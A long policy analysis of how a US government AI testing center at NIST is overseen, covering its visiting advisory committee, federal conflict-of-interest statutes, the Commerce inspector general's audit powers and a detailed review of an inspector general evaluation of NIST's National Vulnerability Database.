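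The committee's agenda for 11 February 2026 set aside 20 minutes for an annual ethics briefing by Zachary Prager, a lawyer in the Commerce Department's ethics division. Minutes from February 2022 record that, at an earlier briefing, members discussed the use of inside information, possible restrictions on buying shares when a company first goes public, and whether to list the investments held inside a limited partnership (NIST, 2022). The first two topics could matter a great deal to an adviser who hears about an unreleased AI model.

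The main rule on recusal is section 208 of title 18, a criminal statute. It bars members from taking part in a "particular matter", such as a contract or an investigation, if the outcome would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child or an employer. Two exceptions weaken the rule for advisory committees.

- Members may discuss a matter that affects a whole industry, even if it affects their employer too, as long as the employer would not feel it differently from similar companies. This exception covers an interest that comes from the member's job, but it does not cover shares.
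- The official who appointed a member may waive the ban in writing, after reviewing the member's disclosure form, if the government's need for the person's services outweighs the possible conflict. For this committee, that official is the NIST director.

Chau, for example, could join a general discussion of how the center should test AI models. If the committee reviewed the agreement with OpenAI and a change to it would clearly affect AMD's sales, he would have to stay out of that review unless the director granted a waiver. The effect on AMD would often be too remote for the rule to apply.

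The charter also defines a quorum as a majority of the members who have no conflict of interest in the matter under discussion. The March 2026 minutes mention no recusals, and nothing members discussed that day would obviously have required one.

### What NIST told the committee before 2026

The center was on the committee's program by June 2024. The AI slides that NIST (2024) prepared for that month's meeting list Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US AI Safety Institute, as a speaker. Kelly had taken the job about four months earlier.

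Later NIST slides listed the tasks that President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 gave the institute. It had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release. It also had to issue guidance to developers on managing risks, coordinate classified tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with other agencies, and report annually on its activities to the President's national security adviser, with the first report due within 270 days. The committee could therefore have known that the White House was due to receive a full account of the institute's work, and could have asked for an unclassified version.

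### February and March 2026

NIST's *February 11-12, 2026 VCAT Agenda* (2026) set aside one hour of the two-day meeting for AI. Austin Mayron, then the center's acting director, was one of four speakers on the panel, so the center might have had 15 or 20 minutes.

The meeting probably did not take place as planned. The March meeting covered many of the same topics, and NIST welcomed Cheung there as a new member, although his term must have started in September 2025. The Federal Register's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology* (2025) had also announced a meeting for 28 and 29 October 2025, but those dates fell during that autumn's government shutdown. The committee may therefore have gone from June 2025 to March 2026 without a full meeting.

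NIST's *Minutes, March 27, 2026* (2026) is the best record of what the committee heard about the center. The members met online from 10:00 a.m. to 3:45 p.m. Four officials gave the AI update, but only Andrew Kane, the center's chief of staff, worked at the center. The others described AI research in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the agency's internal use of AI. Chris Fall of the Commerce Department, who took charge of the center a month later, was in the audience.

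One of the 28 slides NIST showed covered the center's partnerships. It listed what developers provide and two purposes for sharing test results with them in confidence: improving safeguards and developing better testing methods. It did not name any developer. The entry under "organizations" was "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA" (an MOU is a memorandum of understanding).

That phrase is ambiguous, and a member could have cleared it up by asking. It could mean three memorandums in total, covering developers, the British institute and the General Services Administration, or three with developers plus one with each of the other two bodies. NIST had announced only two agreements with developers by then, so the second reading would mean there was a third that the public didn't know about.

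The slide before it described the center's tests, and the only published reports it listed were two about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Together, the two slides show that the center publishes its findings about a Chinese company's models but shares its findings about American partners' models in confidence. There are innocent reasons for this, since anyone can download DeepSeek's models and the center needs the American companies' consent, but an outside adviser might still ask about it.

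Another place to start would have been Kane's list of the center's aims, which included spreading the use of AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The center was also preparing guidelines that would benefit the companies whose models it tests by helping developers prevent "distillation", in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a better one.

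NIST ended the presentation by asking the committee how to engage outside groups on AI, which other AI topics interested the members, and how to speed up partnerships and the recruitment of AI researchers. It did not ask how the center should protect its independence while doing these things.

The minutes sum up the members' response in three phrases: coordination between NIST's laboratories, the use of AI within NIST, and the evolution of the NIST AI Consortium. The consortium is relevant because developers belong to it. The minutes do not indicate that anyone asked about the terms of testing agreements, the handling of draft reports or staff who come from AI companies.

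The minutes do not record who asked what or how officials replied. That is very little detail, given that the law requires a full and accurate description. Readers cannot tell from the minutes whether a question about the consortium was pointed or polite. NIST also posted a video of the meeting, which is a better basis for judging the members' curiosity.

The rest of the day helps explain why the center got so little attention. Officials told the committee that NIST's main research budget had fallen by $13.25 million, that its maintenance backlog stood at $1.7 billion, and that closing the full gap in its buildings would cost $5 billion. They also discussed how to protect staff from wildfire at the campus in Boulder, Colorado, which shares its only road with two neighboring communities, and how to restart a research reactor that had an accident in 2021. The center's $10 million is less than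 one percent of NIST's $1.8 billion budget, a smaller share than the center got of the meeting.

### June 2026 and the closed session

The committee next met on 16 and 17 June, in Rockville, Maryland. Since March, the center had changed directors and signed agreements with three more developers, and the President had issued an executive order on AI testing two weeks before the meeting.

NIST's *June 16 - 17, 2026 VCAT Agenda* (2026) gave none of this its own slot. It covered manufacturing, cybersecurity, robotics, quantum technology, biotechnology, standards, laboratory strategy and the budget, but had no session on AI and no speaker from the center. The budget slides did include the funding that NIST wanted for the center. Officials may also have mentioned the center in the ten minutes for organizational news or in the cybersecurity session. The agenda shows only what was planned, and it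 already listed Raman as NIST director two weeks before he took office.

The first two hours of the meeting were closed to the public. The Federal Register (2026) notice listed the subjects as NIST's organizational policy, its current and future budgets, and how it sets priorities among programs. A senior administrative official of the Commerce Department decided to close the session under a provision of the Government in the Sunshine Act, which allows this when early disclosure would be likely to seriously frustrate an action an agency is planning. The Federal Register's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology* (2024) had also announced a partly closed meeting, for June 2024.

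The closed session probably did not look at testing agreements in any detail. Agencies can close a meeting to protect trade secrets or classified information, but NIST used neither ground. It would have been expected to use one of them if it had planned to show members a developer's files or the center's classified results. The session may well have dealt with the center's funding or its place in the organization.

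NIST made it hard for the public to take part in the open sessions. It published the notice on Friday 5 June, 11 days before the meeting, and anyone who wanted to attend or speak had to register by 5:00 p.m. the following Monday and come in person. NIST promised about half an hour for public comments in the notice, but the agenda allowed ten minutes. In March the only member of the public who spoke was a technology support intern for the city of St. George, Utah, who asked NIST to make its guidance more practical for local governments. An AI researcher could have used the same slot to raise concerns about the center.

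The June agenda ended with a discussion of topics for a meeting in October 2026. NIST does not appear to have published an agenda or minutes for that meeting by early December. The meeting would have been the committee's first chance to question Raman as head of both organizations and to ask why the center had stopped publishing its research.

### From annual reports to action

The committee bases the recommendations in its annual report on its members' discussions. The report for 2022 came out in March 2023, eight months before the government announced the US AI Safety Institute, so the report for 2023 was the first that could have covered the center.

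The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *2024 Annual Report* (April 2025) opens with praise for NIST's contribution to national security technology and to the competitiveness of American industry and science. NIST replied at the June 2025 meeting. *NIST's Response to VCAT 2024 Annual Report Recommendations* (Boehm, 2025) lists each recommendation with the action the agency had taken.

In the first, the committee asked NIST to better explain that measurement science is the foundation of all its work. NIST added a section on this to its homepage, linked it to a page of common questions, and promoted a blog post by its chief measurement scientist. This met the committee's request, and anyone can confirm the changes on NIST's website.

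A recommendation about the center's dealings with developers would be harder to follow up. If the committee advised NIST to record every change a developer requests to a draft report, NIST could reply a few months later that it now does so, and the members would have to take its word for it. They could repeat the recommendation the next year or mention their doubts to Congress.

At the March 2026 meeting, the members planned their next report, which covers 2025. They chose to focus on the budget, grants that Congress earmarks for outside recipients, ways to charge for NIST's services, coordination between agencies, and the overlap between new technologies. AI is one of those technologies in NIST's strategy, so the report may discuss the center there, but the minutes do not list it as a topic. Earmarks are an understandable choice because they had reached $663 million, or 36 percent of NIST's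 budget, and the agency has to manage much of this money without funds for extra staff.

### The National Academies' assessments

NIST also pays the National Academies, a private non-profit institution that advises the government on science, to assess NIST laboratories under an annual contract. Its panels of scientists and engineers judge the quality and effectiveness of a laboratory's work and whether the laboratory has the resources it needs.

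These panels look more closely at the work than the visiting committee does. For fiscal year 2024, NIST asked for a review of its Information Technology Laboratory. The panel toured the laboratory, spoke to researchers one on one and sent further questions afterwards. Its report (National Academies, *An Assessment of Selected Divisions*, 2025) went through independent peer review before publication. The panel praised the laboratory's results but thought it needed a more structured strategic plan (National Academies, *Overarching Themes, Key Recommendations, and Chapter Recommendations*, 2025). The report also has a chapter on how the laboratory responded to advice from earlier assessments.

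NIST pays for the panel's work and chooses which laboratory it reviews, but does not run the panel. The Federal Advisory Committee Act bars an agency from using advice from a National Academies committee that the agency has managed or controlled.

The assessments do not appear to have covered the center, because they deal with NIST's six measurement and standards laboratories and the center is not one of them. It is also not part of the Information Technology Laboratory, which runs a separate AI program. A panel of this kind could judge whether the center's hacking tests measure what they are supposed to, or whether its staff have enough computing power. The visiting committee is poorly placed to judge either. The panel would be less suited to examining contract terms or conflicts of interest. The reviews are done under a contract, so NIST could probably add the center to a future review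 without asking Congress.

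## The inspector general's powers over the center

The Commerce Department's inspector general routinely examines contract terms and conflicts of interest, and the office's staff have a legal right to files that the visiting committee can only request. The office's powers come from the Inspector General Act of 1978, now sections 401 to 424 of title 5 of the US Code.

### Appointment, reports and the urgent letter

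Under section 403 (published on govinfo), the President appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent. The President is supposed to choose without regard to party, based on the candidate's integrity and skill in a field such as accounting, law or investigations.

The President can also remove the inspector general. Current law, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025), requires the President to send both houses of Congress "detailed and case-specific reasons" at least 30 days beforehand. Congress added the notice period in 2008 and the requirement for detailed reasons in 2022.

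Only the Secretary, or the Deputy Secretary if the Secretary delegates the job, may supervise the inspector general. The NIST director therefore has no authority over an audit of the center.

Section 405 requires the inspector general to report on the office's work every six months. The report goes to the Secretary, who has 30 days to send it to Congress and may attach comments. Under the same section, the inspector general reports "particularly serious or flagrant" problems to the Secretary immediately, in what is often called a seven-day letter, and the Secretary must send the letter to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general rarely write these letters, but one might be justified if NIST flatly refused to show auditors a testing agreement.

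The office also talks to Congress directly. In the six months to September 2025, its leaders held more than 30 briefings and meetings with staff from eight committees, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025).

### Whether the Secretary can stop an audit

Under Section 403, the Secretary of Commerce and the Deputy Secretary may not prevent the inspector general from starting, carrying out or completing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena during one. The Department of Commerce's order *Inspector General* (2020) applies the same ban to every officer and employee and requires them to cooperate.

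The act does give this power to the Secretary of Defense (section 408), the Secretary of the Treasury (412), the Attorney General (413) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (417). They can block their inspectors general on listed grounds, such as protecting intelligence or a criminal investigation. The Treasury's list also includes protecting policy deliberations that could move markets. Congress must receive notice when a department head uses the power.

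Some department heads' power to block an inspector general's audit also affects AI testing outside the center. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency did much of the work on the White House's unpublished testing framework, and all three are under Secretaries with that power. If the administration moved the center's classified tests to the Defense Department, those tests would also come under a Secretary who can block an audit.

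A Commerce Secretary who disliked an audit could reject its recommendations or propose a smaller budget for the inspector general's office, but neither would end the audit.

### What the office could obtain from the center

Section 406, also on govinfo, gives the inspector general timely access to all records and other materials "available to" the department that relate to its programs. This right overrides any other law, except one passed by Congress that names the inspector general and limits the access. The secrecy rules for CRADAs do not name the inspector general and limit access in this way, so they do not override the right.

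Auditors could therefore read the testing agreements, the center's correspondence with developers, raw test results and every saved draft of a report. They could also read the financial disclosure forms of the center's staff and interview the people who wrote the drafts.

The words "available to" may extend this right beyond the center's own files. If an agreement allowed the center's staff to inspect test logs on a developer's servers, the inspector general could argue that those logs were available to the department, though the developer might well disagree.

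The inspector general's right to see NIST's files is hard to enforce. The office can subpoena a private company and ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, but it may not subpoena a federal agency. If NIST withheld a file, the next step would be to report the refusal to the Secretary. If the Secretary sided with NIST, the office could tell Congress.

Commerce's inspector general has less access to other agencies' files. National Security Agency (NSA) staff who join one of the center's tests may keep their own notes, which the inspector general can only request. The NSA must help "insofar as is practicable", unless an existing restriction prevents it.

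Access does not include a right to publish, because section 406 leaves in place every legal ban on public disclosure.

### What it could obtain from a developer

The inspector general can subpoena documents, data and physical objects from a private company, and a federal district court can order the company to comply. The material must be necessary for the office's own work, which is to oversee the Commerce Department.

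The inspector general's office could subpoena Alder, the hypothetical developer whose model the center tested, for records of its dealings with the center. These would include Alder's comments on the draft report, its notes of calls about the wording, any job offers to the testers, and logs of tests that Alder ran on the center's behalf. The office would have a weaker claim to safety research that Alder never discussed with the center. Courts usually enforce an agency's subpoena if the request is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant. This standard is fairly easy to meet, but a company with good lawyers can delay for months.

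A subpoena to Alder would also let auditors check the center's records against Alder's. If an email about a softened sentence were missing from NIST's files, Alder might still have it.

The office cannot force Alder's engineers to answer questions. Section 406 allows it to take sworn statements from willing witnesses, but it cannot subpoena testimony. The Defense Department's inspector general, by contrast, can subpoena witnesses.

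A developer that deliberately misled the center about its model could face prosecution under section 1001 of title 18, which makes it a crime to knowingly give a federal agency a materially false statement. The False Claims Act, a common tool against dishonest suppliers, would be harder to use against a developer that lends the center a model for free, because the act concerns claims for government money. By contrast, a contractor that had sold gene-sequencing systems to federal agencies paid $9.8 million under the act in 2025 to settle allegations about security flaws in those systems, the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General reported.

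### Protection for employees who complain

Auditors could learn which files to open from complaints by the center's employees. Section 407 lets the inspector general receive employees' complaints about lawbreaking, mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority or danger to the public. The office must keep the employee's identity confidential unless the employee consents to its release or the inspector general decides that an investigation makes disclosure unavoidable. Managers may not punish an employee for complaining unless the employee knew the complaint was false or made it with willful disregard for the truth.

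The center is so small that colleagues could probably guess who had complained. Most federal employees who suffer retaliation have to take their case to a separate agency, the Office of Special Counsel.

The center's staff can go to the inspector general despite any promise of secrecy to a developer. Federal law requires agencies' nondisclosure agreements to state that employees keep this right.

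A developer's employees can call the office's hotline too, but section 407 does not protect them from their employer. A different law protects employees of federal contractors and grant recipients, but it may not cover someone whose company has only an unpaid testing agreement.

### Audits, evaluations and investigations

The office does three kinds of work, and they would answer different questions about the center.

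| | Audit | Evaluation | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical question about the center | Do its procedures protect test findings from developers' influence? | How well did it handle one group of tests? | Did a particular employee break the law? |
| Usual trigger | A risk assessment, a legal requirement or a request from Congress | The same | A complaint, a tip or something an auditor noticed |
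| Standards | Government auditing standards, which GAO writes | More flexible standards from a council of inspectors general | The council's standards for investigations |
| Usual result | A public report with recommendations | The same | Prosecution, a settlement, discipline or no action |

Commerce's report numbers end in "A" for an audit and "I" for an evaluation. Both follow much the same path, although an evaluation can be narrower and quicker. An audit of the center would go roughly like this:

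1. The office chooses the subject. Andrew Katsaros, who heads audits and evaluations, also leads its risk assessment and annual planning, according to AICPA's *Andrew Katsaros CPA*, a biography for an accountants' conference.
2. It announces the audit in a memo to NIST that states the objective, and lists the project on its website.
3. In the fieldwork stage, auditors interview staff and examine records. They might pick ten of the center's evaluations and compare every draft with the final version.
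4. They send NIST a draft report. NIST usually has about 30 days to reply, and the final report normally includes its reply, so readers can see what the agency disputed.
5. The office publishes the final report, without any legally protected material, and recommends changes.
6. The department must decide what to do about each recommendation within six months and finish any action within 12 months of the report. If it misses the second deadline, the inspector general must list the matter in every six-monthly report to Congress until the department finishes.

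The inspector general's recommendations do not bind the department. It must decide by the deadlines whether to accept them, but if it refuses, the inspector general can only explain the disagreement to Congress and the public.

An audit also depends on what staff wrote down. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes an evaluation of how the Census Bureau chose sites for a trial census. The bureau could not produce records of its reasoning, so the evaluators could not verify how it chose the sites. The same could happen at the center if a developer asked for wording changes only by telephone. Auditors would criticize the missing records, but they might never learn why the wording changed.

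An investigation usually starts with a complaint and no public announcement. The office screens the complaint and may assign special agents, who can carry firearms, make arrests and seek search warrants. If they find reasonable grounds to suspect a federal crime, the inspector general must report it promptly to the Attorney General. The Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute or sue.

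The Commerce Department can still act on a case that the Justice Department declines to pursue. In 2025 the Justice Department declined to seek civil remedies against a business-development organization that had exaggerated the results of its federal grant. The inspector general sent the case back to the Commerce Department, which canceled the organization's funding. For a member of the center's staff, the equivalent would be discipline or dismissal.

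### Conflict-of-interest law for the center's staff

Two criminal statutes cover much of the movement of staff between developers and the center. Section 208 of title 18, which also applies to the visiting committee, governs people while they work for the government. Section 207 restricts what they do after they leave.

A test of one company's model is a "particular matter" under section 208, so an employee whose shares in Alder would clearly gain or lose value from the test would have to sell them, stay out of the work or get a written waiver. Ethics regulations exempt small holdings, generally up to $15,000 in a company directly involved in the matter, but only if the shares are publicly traded, so the exemption doesn't cover an employee paid in the stock of an unlisted AI company.

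Section 208 also treats a possible future employer's interests as the employee's own. A tester who negotiated for a job with Alder while testing its model could be committing a crime even if the test was fair.

Past employment alone does not breach the statute. An engineer who had left Alder six months earlier and kept no financial ties to it would come under a less strict ethics regulation. For a year after leaving, the engineer should stay out of matters involving Alder if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless an ethics official approves. The center may need these approvals often if it recruits from developers.

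A former tester may never contact the government on Alder's behalf to influence a specific matter that the tester worked on personally and substantially. For two years after leaving, the ban also covers specific matters that were pending under the person's official responsibility during their last year in the job. Certain senior officials may not lobby their old agency about any matter for one year after leaving.

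Section 207 does not stop anyone from taking a job at Alder. The former tester could tell Alder's engineers how the center tends to test models, as long as the advice did not reveal protected information. The statute also exempts communications that solely provide scientific or technical information under procedures the agency accepts. This exception makes sense for a research agency, but explaining a test result can be hard to distinguish from arguing for a more favorable interpretation of it.

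The inspector general could learn of a suspected breach from a colleague who complained, an ethics lawyer who spotted a problem in a disclosure form, or auditors who found a tester's name in a developer's job correspondence. Investigators would compare the dates of shareholdings or job talks with the dates of the employee's work on the test.

In the six months to March 2026, an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office agreed to pay $500,000 in a civil settlement over conflict-of-interest allegations that arose from an investigation by the Commerce Department's inspector general.

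These statutes do not cover a tester who has no shares in a company and no job offer from it, but is lenient toward it out of habit or sympathy. An audit that compared the center's drafts would be more likely to reveal such leniency.

### Who leads the office

The office has no confirmed leader. Duane Townsend runs it under the title "Performing the Duties of Inspector General" (Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, *Performing the Duties of Inspector General*). Agencies often use this wording when the legal time limit for an "acting" official has run out. Townsend has led the office since 7 July 2025, according to Wikipedia's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Office of Inspector General*.

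Townsend has been a federal criminal investigator since 1994 and joined the office in 2013, after 22 years in the Army. He is a career investigator rather than a political figure, which counts in his favor. His background prepares him better for a conflict-of-interest case than for a dispute over whether a hacking test measured the right skill.

The department has had no Senate-confirmed inspector general since at least the spring of 2024. Roderick Anderson was acting inspector general then, and a congressional committee was investigating the office. According to a statement on Vote Smart, the committee concluded that much of the senior leadership was "entangled in the allegations" and asked for an acting head from outside. President Biden chose Jill Baisinger, chief of staff in the Interior Department's inspector general's office (Doyle, 2024, *Interior's OIG chief of staff gets acting top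 spot at Commerce*).

A permanent appointment did not look close in late 2026. On 17 November, the U.S. Senate's *Nominations in Committee (Civilian)* listed nominees for inspector general at NASA, the General Services Administration and the departments of the Interior, State and Education, but none for Commerce. The Senate had confirmed an inspector general for the Justice Department earlier in the year, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Republicans Confirm Four US Attorneys, Four US Marshals* (2026).

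Townsend, the acting inspector general, has the same legal powers as a confirmed one. He may find it harder to use them against the administration, because the President can replace him with another official from an inspector general's office. The law requires 30 days' notice and reasons for that change too.

### Budget and technical staff

In recent years, Congress has given the office tens of millions of dollars a year, several times the center's $10 million. The Secretary receives the office's budget request and can comment on it, but section 406 requires the President's budget to show the inspector general's original figure. If the President proposes less, the inspector general can tell Congress that the cut would substantially inhibit the office's work.

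The office has to cover 14 parts of the department with this money. They include broadband grant programs worth almost $49.8 billion and a semiconductor program that can award up to $125 billion in funding, loans and guarantees. An auditor who ranked subjects by the money at risk would put the center near the bottom. National security and how little the public can see of the center's work would be better reasons to audit it.

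The office has a respectable technical record. In 2025 it reported on how the patent office governs its AI tools, after testing two of the six in use. It also simulated an attack on the networks of the bureau that enforces export controls, and found that the bureau could not effectively detect or respond to the attack. But neither project required the office to judge whether an advanced model could help someone make a biological weapon.

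The office can hire outside experts for technical questions, as it did when it contracted with the Institute for Defense Analyses to evaluate the National Weather Service's tornado warnings. At the center, it would need experts who understand advanced models but don't work for the companies that build them. An audit of who changed a report, and when, would need far less technical help.

### The January 2025 dismissals

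On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. They received identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Trump had not given Congress 30 days' notice. Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. None of them came from the Commerce Department, where the inspector general post was already vacant.

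Judge Ana Reyes ruled on their case in September 2025. She concluded that the President had almost undoubtedly broken the act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. She still refused to reinstate them, because the President could give proper notice and remove them again 30 days later. She called the failure to give notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach" (Government Executive, 2025). She put off ruling on back pay until the Supreme Court had decided a separate case about the President's power to remove officials.

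On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not bar the President from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The inspectors general's case then resumed, and in July Reyes told both sides to prepare for motions that could decide it without a trial.

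Inspectors general never had "for cause" protection from removal, so *Slaughter* did not take it away. But the ruling makes it much less likely that Congress could now give them that protection, as some members had proposed. The courts may yet answer the narrower question of whether Congress can require notice and reasons before a removal in the dismissed inspectors general's case.

### The argument over presidential removal

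The administration told Reyes that the President may remove inspectors general without showing cause or waiting 30 days after giving notice. This position rests on the theory that the President answers to voters for what the executive branch does, and so needs to be able to dismiss the people who use its powers. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that Congress may not force a President to keep "those with whom he cannot work" (quoted by Ballotpedia). An inspector general can subpoena companies and read almost any file in a department, so a President could reasonably object to keeping a distrusted one for another month.

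The act already lets the President remove an inspector general for any reason. It requires only an explanation and a short wait, which give Congress time to find out whether the removal would disrupt an investigation. CBS News reported that the top Republican and the top Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee both told Trump the dismissals had not followed the law. Presidents had complied before. The Congressional Research Service lists notices from Obama in 2009, Trump in 2020 and Biden in 2024.

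The reply is the stronger argument about how the office should work. An inspector general cannot set policy or give the department orders, so a 30-day wait constrains the President little, and an official who can be fired without notice has a reason to avoid awkward subjects. The argument may still fail in court after *Slaughter*. Even if the notice rule survives, Reyes's ruling suggests that a President who ignores it may have to pay the dismissed official but not reinstate them.

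When a President removes an inspector general, the act also requires the acting successor to report to Congress within 15 days on the projects under way at the time of the removal. If the office had been auditing the center, Congress would at least know about the audit and could ask about it.

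## What the inspector general has examined at NIST

The inspector general's office does not appear to have published any audit, evaluation or investigation of the center, though it has often examined other NIST programs. Its May 2026 report on one of these, a highly technical program that costs slightly less than the center, is the best guide to what an audit of the center could achieve.

### Where the center is missing

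The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) told Congress in its fiscal year 2027 budget request that it focuses its oversight on the department's most serious management challenges, which the law requires it to list every year. A program on that list is therefore more likely to face an audit.

The December 2025 edition of the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* has a section on AI. It covers the department's own use of AI: the White House's deadlines for adopting it, a 35 percent staff shortage among the department's information technology officials, and the patent office's AI tools. Other passages suggest that AI could help with cybersecurity and with catching illegal exports. An appendix lists the inspector general's two past reports on AI and other new technologies, both of which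 are about the patent office.

The next edition of the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2026) came out on 1 October 2026. The office's public summary of the report does not mention AI testing, though the center's work would fit under one of the report's three headings, "Safeguarding National Security and American Business Interests".

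The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026) describes 23 projects. Two are at NIST, one on awards to manufacturing institutes and the other on payments to semiconductor companies. None of the 23 concerns the center under any of its names.

The center also does not appear among the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's latest reports and announcements as of November 2026. The first item on that list is the *FY 2026 Audit of the Department's Compliance with Geospatial Data Act Requirements*. The closest match is a new audit of a test laboratory belonging to FirstNet, the wireless network for emergency services. The auditors will check whether the laboratory operates effectively, efficiently and within the rules, and they could do the same for the center.

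The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General may have mentioned the center briefly in one of its six-monthly reports since 2024, or investigated it without publishing anything. The office issued 12 investigative reports in the six months to September 2025, but an inquiry that ended without findings might never become public.

### The vulnerability database

The National Vulnerability Database is NIST's free public catalog of security flaws in software and hardware. Researchers and companies report flaws through a separate program sponsored by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST's contractors then add details, including how severe each flaw is and which product versions it affects. Companies and government agencies use these details, often automatically, to decide what to fix first.

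NIST's contract for work on the National Vulnerability Database lapsed in February 2024, and processing almost stopped. Two months later, more than 50 cybersecurity professionals wrote to Congress and the Commerce Secretary to ask for an investigation. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General began a review in June 2025. It had announced the project as an audit, but published it as *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* on 26 May 2026.

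The evaluators asked whether NIST's way of handling new flaws worked and could last. They also asked whether NIST had a sound plan to clear its backlog and prevent another. They looked at the period from October 2023 to December 2025, and used several methods:

- They read contracts, written procedures, notes of team meetings and NIST's funding agreement with the cybersecurity agency.
- They interviewed managers, analysts, industry users and officials at the cybersecurity agency, and had analysts at NIST's Maryland campus take them through the process.
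- They sent a questionnaire to the people who had signed the open letter.
- They downloaded the database's records and calculated how many flaws NIST had processed each month, and how quickly.
- They had their own cybersecurity specialists score a random sample of flaws, to see how far the results depended on the scorer.

### What the evaluators found

In May 2024 NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. That would have required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, and NIST has never processed more than 5,000. The evaluators estimated that even a fully trained team with no other duties would have processed only about 5,300 a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

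The evaluators blamed poor planning. NIST had known since July 2022 that its contractor, having been bought by a larger company, could not compete for the next contract, which was reserved for small businesses. But NIST did not have a replacement in place until May 2024. It also had no strategic plan for the database. After the evaluators asked about one, managers said they had begun to write it, but they did not finish in time for the review.

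The delays also affected urgent cases. Of the 226 flaws the evaluators checked that attackers were already exploiting, NIST took more than one weekday to process 34 percent. The evaluators chose the one-weekday limit because NIST had not set a limit for these cases.

The evaluators also found duplicated work. In May 2024 the cybersecurity agency started adding details about the same flaws as NIST, using the same contractor. The evaluators counted at least 21,000 instances of both agencies doing the same task, and estimated that NIST had wasted about $200,000. That is less than $10 per instance, so the lack of coordination is a bigger concern than the money.

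The finding on severity scores is weaker than it looks. Two of the office's specialists scored each flaw in the sample and agreed on only eight of 69, or 12 percent. But they counted as agreeing only if they matched on every rating behind the score, and different ratings can produce similar scores. The test also used the office's specialists rather than NIST's analysts, who train for several months and double-check each other's scores.

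The evaluators concluded that NIST should usually not score a flaw that someone else had already scored. They estimated that this would free about $800,000 over two years.

Of the users who answered the questionnaire, 90 percent were dissatisfied with how often NIST reported on the backlog, and 75 percent relied on the database less than before. The respondents had signed a letter of complaint, so they were probably more critical than the average user, but 80 percent still said the database offered information they could not get elsewhere.

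The office made six recommendations. It asked NIST to:

1. write a strategic plan for the database;
2. set a target date for clearing the backlog, with milestones and priority for critical flaws;
3. adopt a policy that keeps its own severity scoring to a minimum;
4. give outside parties an efficient way to supply information about affected products;
5. coordinate with the cybersecurity agency immediately;
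6. develop a plan for communicating with users.

### NIST's reply

NIST agreed to all six recommendations on 23 April, three weeks after it received the draft, and attached nine pages of objections from its lawyers. The lawyers argued that the draft was unfair and incomplete. They said it left out laws that shape the database and ignored the effect of AI, which they linked to a surge in newly discovered flaws. They also said it wrongly suggested that managers had been unwilling to ask for money. According to the lawyers, the managers had asked, and NIST had provided about $2.3 million in one-time funds in 2024 and $2 million in 2025.

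NIST's lawyers wrote that the law requires it to score the severity of flaws. In separate technical comments, however, NIST conceded that the law may not require it to repeat the work for every flaw, and that doing so was "no longer sustainable".

The office added some legal background to the final report but rejected the charge that it had broken professional standards for evaluations. It printed NIST's reply in full.

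The draft may have influenced NIST before the final report came out. On 15 April, 13 days after the draft's date, NIST announced that it would process only flaws that met new criteria. Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reported that NIST then had until 25 July to submit a formal action plan.

An audit of the center could lead to a similar argument about standards. No statute specifies in detail how NIST must run the database, so the evaluators relied partly on the White House budget office's general guidance on managing programs. The center has no founding statute, so auditors would have to choose a standard for judging its independence from developers, and NIST's lawyers could challenge that choice.

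### Which methods would work at the center

| Method | Use at the center |
|---|---|
| Reading agreements, procedures and meeting notes | Yes. The files should include testing agreements, draft reports and developers' comments |
| Comparing promises with capacity | Yes. Auditors could compare the tests the center has agreed to run with its staff and computing power |
| Measuring delays | Yes, if the center recorded dates. Auditors could check whether unwelcome results took longer to come out |
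| Looking for duplicated work | Partly. Other agencies hold many records about the government's AI tests, and the office can only request those |
| Sending questionnaires to users | Partly. Few outsiders see the results, and developers have an interest in the answers |
| Repeating a sample of the work | Only in a limited form |

The evaluators could rescore flaws because their descriptions are public and do not change. A test of an unreleased AI model is harder to repeat because the developer may have withdrawn access or replaced the model, and the same model can answer differently each time.

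Auditors could still grade saved records of a test a second time. The center's staff decided that the model from Alder, the hypothetical developer, had completed 61 of 200 hacking tasks. Two outside specialists could each grade the records of 50 of those tasks without seeing the center's marks. If they agreed with each other but found many more successes than the center had, the auditors would have good reason to ask why. This would test only the grading, not whether the tasks were hard enough or whether the staff had given the model enough time.

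The evaluators' attitude to independent checks would be a bad fit for the center. NIST officials told them that a second opinion from NIST was useful because companies might score their own flaws too leniently. The evaluators dismissed this argument because NIST had given them no evidence of biased scores. Their position is defensible for a public database with an enormous backlog, especially since a company may know more about its own product than NIST does.

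The purpose of the center's work is to provide a second opinion. If auditors treated its repetition of a developer's own test as duplication, they could save some money but remove the only outside check on that test. They might also find no evidence of bias in the developer's results because nobody else had tested the model.

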